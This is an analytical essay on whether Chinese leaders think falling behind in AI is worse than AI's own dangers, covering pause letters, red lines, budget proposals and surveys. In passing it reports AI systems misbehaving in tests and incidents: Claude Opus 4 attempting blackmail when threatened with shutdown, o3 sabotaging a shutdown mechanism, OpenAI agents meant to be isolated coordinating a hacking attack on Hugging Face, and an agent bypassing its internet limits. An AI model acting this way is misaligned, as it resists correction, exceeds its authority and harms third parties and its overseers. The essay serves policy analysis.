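A company's selfish motive for warning about AI is a reason to ignore the warning, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. If companies would issue warnings whether or not the danger is real, because warnings help them, then hearing one should leave the estimate at 10%. If companies are twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, the estimate should rise to about 18%. It should fall only if companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger, and nobody quoted here has given a reason to believe that.

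The listener then needs evidence from people with other interests. Gao Wen and his co-authors published their warning about an uncontrolled AGI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had no American product to promote. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) are even harder to suspect of serving Washington. They prepared *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), a report for a Fudan University research center, for the World AI Conference in July 2026. In it, they describe a "de-Sinicised" circle of technology that the United States is building with its allies. In the next part, they treat loss of control as a genuine risk and ask for international red lines against it.

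They took much of their evidence from the American companies that others accuse of hype. They cited tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, when threatened with shutdown, tried to blackmail a fictitious engineer in 84% of scenarios. In other tests they cited, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. Testers had designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. A Chinese report that repeats American results isn't an independent check on them, but it does show that researchers who firmly believe the United States is trying to contain China can still find the warnings credible.

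### The pauses of 2026

Companies' actions against their own interests are better evidence than their statements. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

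OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

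On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

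This case doesn't fit the hype claim well, even if its supporters answer that calling a model too dangerous to release is the best advertisement of all. Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. A business that wants an agent to handle its accounts will not find the agent more appealing because it exceeds its authority. By Altman's own account, OpenAI also lost ground to its competitors by slowing down.

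However, OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its software had broken into someone else's computers, so it had to consider lawsuits, regulators and customers, whatever it believed about catastrophic risk. The August pauses were also short and partial, and the largest training run went ahead after the delay. Zhou's complaint that American laboratories speed up while calling for a slowdown is therefore too simple, but partly right.

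The pauses are strongest as evidence against the claim that the companies don't believe their own warnings. They also show that two leading developers had trouble keeping present systems within bounds. They provide much less evidence about whether a future system could cause a catastrophe, and someone could accept all of this evidence and still think that talk of extinction is exaggerated.

The warnings may not be good for business in general either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) described the laboratories as "in full panic" because they feared that the public disliked AI and despised data centres. The warnings are not the only possible cause of that dislike, and they may impress investors even while they put off voters. But if the companies meant the warnings as publicity, the warnings had not made AI popular.

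### Whom the measures restrain

A measure designed to hold China back should restrain China more than the country that proposes it. The pause letter was very poorly suited to that purpose because no Chinese company had reached its limit. The 2026 pauses restrained only the American companies that made them.

Chip controls, by contrast, restrict China and require nothing of American developers, so they give Chinese critics their best reason for suspicion. The word *anquan* adds to that suspicion because it means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese reader who has seen national security used to justify an embargo might well expect AI safety to be used the same way.

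Some Westerners, such as Amodei, both warn about the dangers of AI and want to deny China the chips it needs to catch up. Someone who fears both uncontrolled AI and the Chinese government would sincerely hold both positions, but a Chinese official cannot easily tell such a person from someone who only wants China to lose. One clue is whether better behaviour by China would change the advocate's mind. Amodei's argument in January 2025 was about which countries should lead, so safer Chinese laboratories would not answer it.

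Recent American policy is evidence against the strongest form of the containment claim. Yao and colleagues describe how Western governments began to play down safety after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. The summits in Paris and then India gave more attention to investment and growth, and the United States and Britain both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Over the same period, according to Yao and colleagues, Washington went from wanting a lead over China to wanting an unbridgeable one. If warnings of catastrophe had been its main tool for restricting China, Washington is unlikely to have dropped them while continuing the restrictions.

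The renaming can also feed suspicion. According to Yao and colleagues, the two institutes used to design guardrails for the technology and now set technical standards and guard against risks from international competition. A Chinese scientist left out by such a body would have trouble believing the reason was purely technical.

American companies also disagree about chip export controls. Anthropic's chief executive wanted tighter controls, while chipmakers wanted looser ones. The Trump administration loosened its restrictions on the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, after lobbying by American companies that stood to lose billions of dollars in sales.

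A rule can hold China back even if nobody intends it to. Su and Jia's point about the non-proliferation treaty applies here, since a system that licensed only companies with a long record of safely training the largest models would favour those that started first. A ceiling on the most capable models would avoid this. Other sensible precautions, such as Zhang Yaqin's proposal to register powerful models and all their copies, would still burden Chinese companies more heavily, since most of them, according to Fu Ying, prefer open-source development.

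## The opposing Chinese view: safety as a condition of development

The Chinese scientists who want more precaution argue that China can't keep developing AI for long unless the technology is safe. This lets them ask for demanding measures without opposing development. They rarely claim that AI is a greater danger to China than falling behind, and most refuse to rank the two dangers.

They disagree about speed, though. Some would accept slower development, at least of the most advanced systems, while others want much more safety work without slowing development. The disagreement is easy to miss because people on both sides use similar phrases and sign some of the same statements.

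### An argument in the Party's terms

Zeng Yi, an AI ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the pause letter that Zhou Hongyi rejected. Defending it in Global Times on 4 June 2023, he wrote that the purpose of controlling AI's risks is "to ensure steady and healthy development", not to hinder it. He said the same of the Statement on AI Risk, a May 2023 warning about human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, the American organisation that published the statement, lists Zeng and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as signatories.

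Zeng's wording is consistent with the principle of coordinating development and security, because he presents caution as serving development. Others argue similarly. Zhang told a government-backed forum in Beijing in March 2024 that scientists and companies should "simultaneously develop and govern", Yicai reported. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, said strict regulation and fast development should not be seen as opposing options, according to China Daily (2026). Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders credibly claim official support, though its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

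This argument makes it harder to see how much precaution slows development. A six-month pause hinders development for six months, whatever its purpose. Zeng's claim makes sense only over a longer period, if slowing down now lets a country avoid an accident that would have set it back further. That prediction may be true, but it needs justification.

Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua, compared AI to cars in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2023). Manufacturers fitted brakes before they sold cars in large numbers, and engineers were still adding protections such as airbags more than a century later. Brakes do let people drive faster, but engineers could improve cars gradually because each crash killed only a few people and the survivors could learn from it. Liang, who was fairly relaxed about AI, was describing a technology with which people can recover from their mistakes,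 and Zeng doubts that AI is such a technology.

### Those who would accept a slowdown

Zeng has been the most consistent. He told Wenhui Bao in May 2023 that companies were all rushing into large models, while few people explained how to prevent the risks. He thought they had begun experimenting too aggressively and before anyone was ready, whereas Zhou Hongyi had said it was too early to worry. Zeng considered a six-month pause necessary but not long enough to think the risks through and prevent them.

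In the Global Times article he called the dangers of near-term AI more urgent than those of AGI, so his case for a pause did not depend on AGI being close. His reason was that present systems process information without understanding it. A system with no understanding of death can't recognise that an operation threatens human lives, and the people in charge may not notice in time. He also wanted three measures that would slow development much less than a pause: developers would release safety solutions, researchers would put AI through extreme stress tests, and all countries would join a global AI safety committee.

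By April 2025 Zeng was the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025). A year later, according to MIRI, he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said it was better "to slow down a bit".

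In October 2023, Yao and Xue joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in writing "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper that Sheehan discusses. They warned that unchecked progress could end in human extinction, and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Others in China asked for less. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports that in November 2023 Zhang Yaqin proposed devoting 10% of capital to safety, and Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had just started an AI company, proposed devoting a fifth of researchers to it.

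Reserving a large share of the budget for safety could delay development as much as a pause would, though it sounds gentler. Suppose a company doubles its research spending every year and has so far spent nothing on safety. If it moves a third of the budget to safety, two-thirds remain for development, and the whole budget must grow by half to bring development spending back to its earlier level, which takes about seven months. The same calculation gives the following delays for the other proposals, assuming that researchers count as the whole budget in Lee's case.

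| Proposal | Share left for development | Delay if spending doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yaqin, 10% | 90% | About 2 months |
| Lee Kai-Fu, one-fifth | 80% | About 4 months |
| Yao and Xue, one-third | 67% | About 7 months |

The company loses this time only once, and it loses less if some of the safety work also improves its products. Even so, under these invented assumptions, Yao and Xue were asking for slightly more delay than the signatories of the pause letter.

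Yao has since supported outright limits on AI development. He helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began near Oxford in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhang Yaqin and others called for "red lines" that would ban the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also lists several signatories from Chinese AI companies, including Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu.

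In October 2025 Yao signed a broader call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the work had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In April 2026 he also signed the statement from the fifth dialogue, in London, whose signatories wanted the law to delay the release of some models.

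Xue's position is less clear. In a July 2026 People's Daily interview (translated by Pekingnology, 2026), he called loss of control the most concerning AI risk and said that humanity must keep ultimate control. He then mentioned, without endorsing a pause, that more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly. He described AI repeatedly improving itself without human engineers and said this stage "must be avoided". Avoiding it would require somebody to stop in time, so he accepts at least one limit on development, the same one he accepted in Beijing two years earlier.

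Zhang Peng's signatures are the most surprising, because he runs a company that builds large models. He signed the red lines and then the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and Zhang was the only one of their chief executives to have signed. A few staff members at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had.

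It is less clear what Zhang gave up by signing the statement. Three weeks before it came out, on the day Zhipu released a new model, he said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to predict when it would arrive, and that by 2030 AI would probably surpass people only in some respects (Business Day, 2025). If superintelligence is that remote, a ban on it would not restrict Zhipu for years, and would restrict the leading American companies first. Zhang may still mean what he signed. His position shows that a Chinese company can support a limit on the most powerful AI while it tries to catch up.

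### Zhou Bowen and the 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants AI safety to catch up with capability without delaying development. His "AI-45° Law", which is a recommendation despite its name, refers to a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line on this graph represents balanced progress, in which safety and capability increase equally.

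*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou co-wrote, places present AI well below the line, with a lot of capability and too little safety, and calls it "crippled AI". The region of the red lines, where AI could do irreversible harm, is farther down and to the right. A "yellow line" comes before it as an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter checks.

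The line almost directly depicts the official demand that development and security get equal weight. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that a similar graph from METR, the American evaluation group, may be another source, because Zhou presented the idea soon after METR published it.

Equal progress, taken literally, would not fix the problem Zhou describes. Suppose AI scores 60 for capability and 20 for safety. If both rise by 10, the gap is still 40, and AI moves parallel to the line without ever reaching it. To close the gap, safety has to improve faster than capability, and if safety research can't speed up enough, developers have to hold capability back. Yang and colleagues allow some deviation from the line. There is also no agreed unit for safety, so two people could plot the same model on opposite sides of the line. The law therefore doesn't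 slow development by itself, but the yellow line might if a government ever made a developer stop there until it had completed the stricter checks.

Zhou's laboratory has put real effort into the other solution, improving safety faster. Logogram credits it with one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. Zhou's goal is to move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", so that developers build safety in from the start. In *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory's researchers reported training a reasoning model to become safer and more capable together, and concluded that the two goals need not conflict.

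That would be a very good answer to the development-first view, but the experiment supports only part of it. The researchers took an already strong model, improved its general abilities further, and only then trained it for capability and safety together. They showed that safety training need not make such a model worse, but not that a developer could do the same with a far more powerful system, or without delaying its release. Logogram also found no obvious fundamental difference between the researchers' method and the usual way of training leading models.

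Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China and chief scientist of the AI security company RealAI, doubts that the conflict can disappear. He has said that people can't make intelligent machines obey completely, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right, beyond some point developers have to choose between a more capable machine and a more obedient one.

### Two who moved in opposite directions

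Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the pause letter. In mid-2025, an interviewer asked him whether pushing for both capability and safety was a contradiction. The Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun* (矛盾), literally means "spear-shield", and Huang replied that people should build stronger shields rather than dull a spear because they worry that it is too sharp.

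Huang did not say he regretted signing the letter. According to Logogram, he claimed in the same interview that it was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. That is implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Supporting a pause does not flatly contradict wanting stronger safeguards rather than weaker AI, because a pause temporarily stops AI from becoming more capable without making it less so. But someone who wants stronger safeguards instead of slower development has given up the main reason for a pause.

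His spear-and-shield comparison fits cyberattacks well, where the attacker and defender use different programs. It fits loss of control less well, where the AI acts on its own and people may need the same kind of AI to defend against it.

Stronger safeguards would also be expensive. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, although he doubted that anyone would do it. Taken literally, his proposal would use half the budget and, on the table's assumptions, delay development by a full year. His own institution has not been a major producer of safety research. He has tended to expect AGI around 2045, which may explain why he sees no need to slow down even though he considers the danger serious.

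Zhang Yaqin has moved the other way. In October 2023 he said it was crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. His 10% proposal was similar, and a company could adopt it without holding back any models. In March 2024 he accepted some limits by signing the red lines in Beijing. In 2025 he joined the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*.

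The London statement of April 2026 would affect models much sooner. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names him and Yao among the scientists who signed it. The signatories expected that within a year people with very few resources could carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for such abilities. A model that crossed a threshold would have to be tested, and its developer would have to delay the release.

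Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) calls for a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises. Release delays could be temporary, to give people time to assess a model and fix the flaws it could exploit. The signatories thought delay was especially important for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Many Chinese companies release their models this way, so Yao and Zhang were supporting a rule that could slow their own country's industry more than America's. A company could still train its next model while waiting to release the current one.

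### Can a country that is behind afford this?

Supporters of the development-first view can reply that OpenAI or Google could give up a third of its budget or half a year and still be ahead, while a Chinese company with fewer chips would fall further behind and might never catch up. Sheehan found that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind as about safety.

The reply is right about a precaution that only China takes, but it is less convincing if everyone takes it. In the example with doubling budgets, if a leader and a follower each move a third of their budget to safety, both lose seven months and the follower is no farther behind. A fixed cost, such as a compulsory audit, would still be harder on the follower.

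Several of the Chinese scientists have proposed an answer to this, though for other reasons. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers proposed that governments treat safety research as a public good, paying for tools to assess risk and sharing them widely. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhang Yaqin signed a similar statement in Venice that September. A follower would gain the most from this because it could use tests that richer companies had already designed, although it would still have to run them on its own scarce chips. Companies may also hesitate to share. Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar of Chinese AI, told Sixth Tone that they worry about revealing what their models can do.

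Xue answers that China is no longer behind. His interviewer at People's Daily suggested that fear of missing a technological revolution had shaped China's collective memory. Xue agreed that the fear exists, but said that China is in the leading group this time and so has a responsibility to "explore the way forward", as the leading countries did in earlier industrial revolutions. Someone who thinks mainly about chips can dispute that China is in the leading group, but Zhou Hongyi can't easily do so because he now thinks China has nearly caught up.

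The scientists can also answer that they aren't asking China to stop alone. The signatories in London said the United States and China have a special responsibility to coordinate. But this makes a Chinese slowdown depend on an American one, and Xue himself saw little reason to expect more from Washington at present. This problem affects pauses and bans most. China could fund more safety research, or follow Zeng's advice on stress tests, without waiting for anyone else.

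Their best answer is that a disaster would set development back more than precautions would. The London signatories pointed to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which devastated the nuclear industry worldwide and still hurts it, although modern reactors are far safer. They argued that an AI catastrophe could destroy public trust in the same way and waste the technology's benefits. Even someone who cares only about China's growth has reason to take this argument seriously, and it gives a concrete meaning to the idea that development needs security.

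Chernobyl harmed companies in countries that had nothing to do with the accident. A careful Chinese developer could likewise suffer for a mistake made in California. A careless developer would keep all the profit from releasing early but bear only part of the damage if something went wrong. Good intentions are therefore not enough, and the argument supports rules for every developer much more strongly than it supports caution by any one of them.

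China was spending very little on safety when the budget proposals first appeared, so the dispute over how much it could afford had hardly begun. Sixth Tone reported in January 2024 that the state had yet to make a major investment in safety research. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was trying to make the decisions of advanced AI systems easier to understand. He estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding for it.

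## How widespread the view is

There is no known poll of Chinese executives, officials and senior scientists on whether falling behind is a greater danger than AI itself. Researchers have surveyed Chinese students, AI workers and the general public on related questions, and 63 eminent scientists took part in a survey in 2021. An estimate of how many leaders hold the development-first view has to be based on those surveys, what leaders say in public, and what their companies do.

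The development-first view and the denial of catastrophic risk need separate estimates of how common they are, because a leader can put development first without denying catastrophic risk, as Zhou Hongyi now does.

### What leaders say in public

Many public statements are available, but the people who collect them usually look for one kind. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled statements by experts and officials in both countries. They searched Chinese texts for the term for artificial general intelligence, added keywords such as "existential risk" and "alignment" as they went, and kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They warned that their search was not systematic and did not try to describe the debate over how plausible the risks are.

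This method can show that some Chinese leaders are worried, but not how many. A scientist who thinks existential risk is nonsense may never write about it, and if he did, his article would not have qualified. Wasil and Durgin could have collected the same examples whether a tenth of China's AI leaders were worried or two-thirds. Three of the seven examples they print on safety and security in China come from a single set of technical requirements, and two of those three are about forbidden content. They cautiously attribute concern about existential risk to "some influential minority" of Chinese scholars.

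MIRI's collection has the same problem, since MIRI set out to find promising signals. The collections also overlap. Andrew Yao appears in those by MIRI, Sheehan, and Fu, and Zeng Yi appears in those by MIRI, Fu, and Wasil and Durgin, so adding up the quotations would count the same few people several times.

Ignoring the statements leads to the opposite mistake of assuming that nobody in China discusses AI's risks. According to Logogram, Thomas Mahnken, who heads an American defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected nobody in China was having a comparable conversation about those risks. By then Gao Wen's paper on uncontrolled AGI was four years old, and several of China's best-known computer scientists had signed a statement in Beijing setting out red lines for AI.

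Politics also limits what Chinese figures say. According to Logogram, prudent people avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they are told to, whether or not they agree with it. Where the leadership has not settled its position, experts can comment quite freely on their own field.

For AI, these limits probably hide opinions at both extremes. An official who thinks China should stop training its largest models has good reason to keep quiet, and an official who finds the idea of losing control of AI absurd has had good reason to do the same since Xi Jinping mentioned it in July 2026. Both can safely say that China must coordinate development and security, so a listener can infer almost nothing about their views from that statement.

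Older statements are therefore better evidence than recent ones. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity scientist, warned in 2020 that AI systems willing to harm people in order to survive would bring disaster. He and Gao wrote before Xi endorsed keeping AI under human control, so they weren't simply following his lead.

Logogram doubts that such warnings are a show for foreigners, because most of those it examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from events with an entirely Chinese audience. It finds it more plausible that some experts, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say about it, may want to be seen among the world's farsighted scientists.

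### The surveys and their results

Zeng Yi ran the survey that comes closest to a poll of leaders. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reported 1,032 valid replies from May to July 2021, well before ChatGPT. It used "strong AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence. Zeng and Sun shared the questionnaire online and on WeChat, and about 29% of respondents were AI researchers or developers. The 63 eminent scientists, who held honours such as fellowships of China's main computing and AI societies, responded to invitations from those societies and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

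CLAI and CAIEG, two research centers that Zeng directs, ran a quick online survey about the pause letter and reported it in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023). A year later, two researchers affiliated with Peking University polled students there and at Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities. The results appeared in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*.

Two international surveys of AI researchers can be compared. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London sent a survey to people who had recently posted AI papers online. In 2023, AI Impacts, a group that concentrates on existential risk, asked researchers to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* examined that survey critically.

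| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | May–July 2021 | 1,032 people in China | Does strong AI pose an existential risk? | 68% yes |
| | | | Should people develop it? | 77% yes |
| | | 63 eminent scientists among them | The same two questions | 72% and 79% yes |
| CLAI and CAIEG | To 4 April 2023 | 566 people in China | Do you support a six-month pause? | 27% yes, above GPT-4; 6% yes, for all large models; 31% no; 30% thought it would not work |
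| Jamestown Foundation | April 2024 | 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua | Should the world pause large AI systems for six months? | 35% yes, 43% no |
| | | | Might AI threaten human existence? | 17% yes, 64% no |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers worldwide | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | Half said 5% or more |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers worldwide | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

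The eminent scientists' answers are the most useful because they show how often the same person holds both opinions. The percentages imply that 44 of the 63 scientists saw an existential risk and 49 wanted strong AI developed, so at least 30 of them, nearly half, must have thought both.

Zeng and Sun did not ask whether falling behind would be worse than the dangers of strong AI, so respondents who wanted strong AI did not necessarily hold the development-first view. The sample was also small, and people who found the topic important were more likely to reply. Most respondents thought strong AI was decades away, and 2050 was the most popular date. Only about 5% of the eminent scientists expected AI to match people by 2030. Many of them could have accepted the danger in principle and still agreed with Zhou, two years later, that it was too early to worry.

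In this survey, Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI rather than large language models, and more than three-quarters of their respondents wanted it. Fu wrongly cites the survey as evidence that most Chinese experts take a negative view of developing large language models, and calls such scepticism the prevailing consensus.

Among the students, 17% saw a threat to human existence, compared with 68% of the people who replied in 2021. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Zeng and Sun asked people to suppose that strong AI existed and then say whether it would be dangerous. The students were asked about AI in general, and only half of them thought it would ever become more intelligent than people. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

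### Who opposes a pause

Opposing a pause is not good evidence that someone denies AI risk. In the 2023 survey, 46% of the people who worked on large models opposed the pause, a higher share than in other fields, but 81% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model that serves the public. Among all opponents of the pause, 83% wanted such a framework.

Their written reasons varied. Some thought the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, and others thought China should respond to the dangers without stopping development. Many thought a real stop was impossible, and one called the letter "just a show". A few thought the models were overrated and the worries meaningless. Only this last group clearly denied the risk, and CLAI and CAIEG do not report how large it was.

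The students answered a question about a worldwide pause, so those who said no were not objecting to China stopping alone. They may still have disliked a pause that kept China in second place, or expected AI to do good, as 80% of them did. In American polls with similar questions, 51% to 61% supported a pause and at most 25% opposed it. The Americans answered in 2023, when the letter was still news, but the difference is so large that timing probably doesn't explain all of it.

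Some readers doubted that the students had answered candidly, since they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. One of the researchers replied in an online discussion of the *Survey* that the students they met had been relaxed and mostly amused by it. A better reason to trust the answers is that the students ranked surveillance first among the risks of AI, which people trying to please the Chinese government would be unlikely to do.

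### Is low concern peculiar to China?

AI researchers elsewhere seldom put existential risk first. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3.4% of the researchers they surveyed named it as their main worry, while 5.1% named hype. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with what Chinese officials call loss of control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each accounted for around a tenth of the answers. Field (2025) also observes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk.

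These researchers may still have taken the danger seriously. A person can believe there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. This is one reason the AI Impacts survey looks so much more alarming. Another is that the way it framed its questions may have put sceptics off. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined an invitation to take part because he thought many of the questions took existential risk for granted.

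Neither international survey establishes how Chinese researchers' views compare with those of researchers elsewhere. About 8% of the people who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked were in China, or roughly 300 researchers, but the article gives no separate results for them. The questionnaire was only in English, so it would have missed people who work mainly in Chinese. There is no known regional breakdown of the AI Impacts answers about extinction.

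Among people outside the field, the evidence that Chinese respondents worry less about AI than Americans do is mixed. The Chinese students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. American adults also ranked AI last in an earlier poll with a nearly identical question. But in another American poll, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 17% of the Chinese students thought AI might threaten human existence. Chinese respondents are therefore probably less worried, but people in both countries tend to rank other dangers above AI.

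### What public optimism can and can't show

Polls usually find the Chinese public very optimistic about AI. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gives a lower figure, 69%, from an unnamed survey. Sixth Tone reports that the research arm of the social app Soul polled nearly 3,500 young people and found them mainly interested in making money from AI.

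This enthusiasm doesn't show that people feel safe. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, connects it with the late 1990s, when the government restructured state industry and more than 24 million workers lost their jobs. She thinks Chinese people learned from such upheavals that they could only adapt, so optimism and fear can look the same from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* supports her point. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 internet users by the Tencent Research Institute, part of one of China's largest technology companies, nearly 80% worried that AI would make their skills less valuable.

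General questions also produce agreement that may not mean much. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, asked more than 900 Chinese respondents to rate statements from 1 to 7. They gave an average of 5.5 to the principle that machines must never decide on life and death without human control, but also 5.0 to the use of an AI defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Many people apparently approved of both. An official who supports keeping AI "always under human control" may likewise approve of systems that operate without it.

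### What companies sign, publish and test

Public pledges are weak evidence of what companies believe. A voluntary promise, such as Zhipu's in Seoul to put safeguards on its large models, shows that a company wants people to associate it with safety, but not whether it would delay a profitable model to keep the promise.

Publications are better evidence, because research costs money. Sheehan reported in August 2024, before DeepSeek's rise, that China's leading companies had published relatively little safety research. They may have done much more since, so his finding is only a starting point for judging them in 2026. Logogram credits much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities to the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

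Chinese companies have to test a model before releasing it to the public, but mostly for content. The 2024 requirements that Wasil and Durgin quote, from the country's main committee for cybersecurity standards, are more precise about content than about long-term risks. If a user enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company must suspend the service for that user. The requirements also tell companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The passage that Wasil and Durgin translate gives no threshold or test for this instruction, so an engineer would have to guess how to comply.

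The document still mentions self-copying and deception, which are standard concerns of safety researchers. The committee's experts evidently knew about these dangers and thought companies should too. But companies are likely to spend their money on following the more exact rule.

ChinaTalk's evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush out their models also suggests that safety testing gets less time in China. A company might rush because its managers don't believe in catastrophic risk, or only because it has too few chips. Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter, yet the academy he chairs has produced little safety research. A company's conduct is therefore a better guide to its priorities than to its leaders' beliefs.

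### An estimate for each group

The following estimates are judgements based on this evidence. Moderate confidence means better data might change the size of the majority but probably not which view holds it. Low confidence means better data could easily change both.

| Group | Hold the development-first view | Deny catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | A large majority (moderate confidence) | A minority (low confidence) |
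| Officials | A majority (moderate confidence) | A small minority (low confidence) |
| Scientists | Perhaps half (low confidence) | About a quarter (moderate confidence) |

Executives have the strongest commercial reason to put development first. Even Du Lan of iFlytek, who asked for safe and controllable AI in 2023, did not want to slow down. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign the superintelligence statement, but that is little evidence of Chinese attitudes, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sign it either. The evidence for estimating how many executives deny the danger is much weaker, because most have said nothing specific about catastrophe. Zhou, Zhang Peng and Lee Kai-Fu have all taken the danger seriously, but they are among the few who have spoken about it. The large-model workers who supported compulsory safety rules are not executives, and many of them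 may have been thinking of fraud or bias rather than catastrophe.

The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that the Chinese scientists who took part in international forums had helped make AI safety a potential policy priority for officials, though secondary to faster economic growth. This fits Sheehan's report that policy advisers often cite the slogan. Official doctrine gives development and *anquan* equal weight, so some officials must disagree with the slogan's ranking. Those who control content have often put political security first. Few officials would publicly deny catastrophic risk now that Xi has referred to loss of control. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is poor evidence of what officials privately believe because, as Sheehan pointed out, the declaration put no new requirements on China, which also had reason to fear exclusion from international rule-making.

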